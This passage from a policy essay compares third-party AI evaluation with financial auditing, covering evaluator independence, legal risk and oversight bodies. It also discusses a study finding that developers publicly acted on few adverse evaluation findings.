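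Shareholders who lose money on false accounts can also sue the audit firm that approved them, and a large firm has the means to pay damages. People harmed by a badly evaluated model would find it much harder to show that the evaluator owed them a legal duty. Researchers who test models uninvited face a different legal risk. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer fully protected outside evaluators and that developers' policies often discouraged them. An evaluator may therefore face more legal risk for finding a flaw without the developer's permission than for missing one in an authorized evaluation.

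AI evaluators have fewer clients than accounting firms do. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 of their published reports on their models. The developers had done 68% of these themselves, and the same few outside organisations kept appearing across companies. But having many clients protects an auditor's independence less than it seems to. Enron's fees were well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could easily have afforded to lose the account, but the Houston partners who ran it and made the decisions could not. An evaluator with dozens of clients would have the same weakness if one team's jobs depended on a single developer.

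Accounting errors are also discovered more often than misjudgments about AI models, and developers can sometimes keep even a correct judgment private. GovAI discusses exit clauses, which might persuade a nervous company to give evaluators access but would also let it block publication of their findings.

No public body can demand an AI evaluator's working papers, repeat part of the work or stop a careless evaluator from practising. Some proposals for licensed verifiers would create a body with these powers. Public oversight of this kind is one of the conditions that audit relies on. It is among the easiest to establish by law, and it is the one for which Gipper and colleagues provide evidence.

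### Whether developers act on what evaluators find

When an auditor refuses to approve a company's accounts, the SEC generally won't accept them, and lenders and investors become alarmed. In AI, the developer usually decides what happens after a bad evaluation result. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study by Stephen Casper and three colleagues at Harvard, looked for signs that developers had responded to evaluations.

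The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings, of which 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under the developers' own safety policies. Of those 211, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk.

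The researchers counted a developer's action as a response only if it was specific, proportionate to the risk, publicly documented and credited to the finding. Such actions included changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. Governments did little more. The study documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

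This doesn't mean that developers ignored 86% of the dangers, because a company may fix a flaw without announcing it, especially if an announcement would show attackers where to look. It may also have already known about the flaw and so see no reason to credit the evaluator. If developers quietly fixed half of the 154, they would have dealt with 57% of all the significant findings, and the public record would look the same. The figures also depend on which findings the researchers judged serious. They cover both academics working alone and evaluators whom developers invited, so they don't show whether a developer listens more to someone it pays.

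Even so, the study shows a problem that greater independence wouldn't solve. An evaluator with no conflict of interest could find a dangerous flaw, publish it and never learn whether the developer did anything about it. The report would give outsiders evidence, which is one of the two jobs O'Neill describes, but it would give the developer little reason to behave better.

The Belfer Center compares AI evaluation with oversight in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes one version, in which a company would have to document what it did about each problem and why, and send this to the verifier and a public oversight body. The verifier would then retest the system to check that the repair works in real use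 and hasn't broken something else. If developers also faced the PCAOB's 12-month deadline, anyone could look up which findings they had still not fixed after 12 months.
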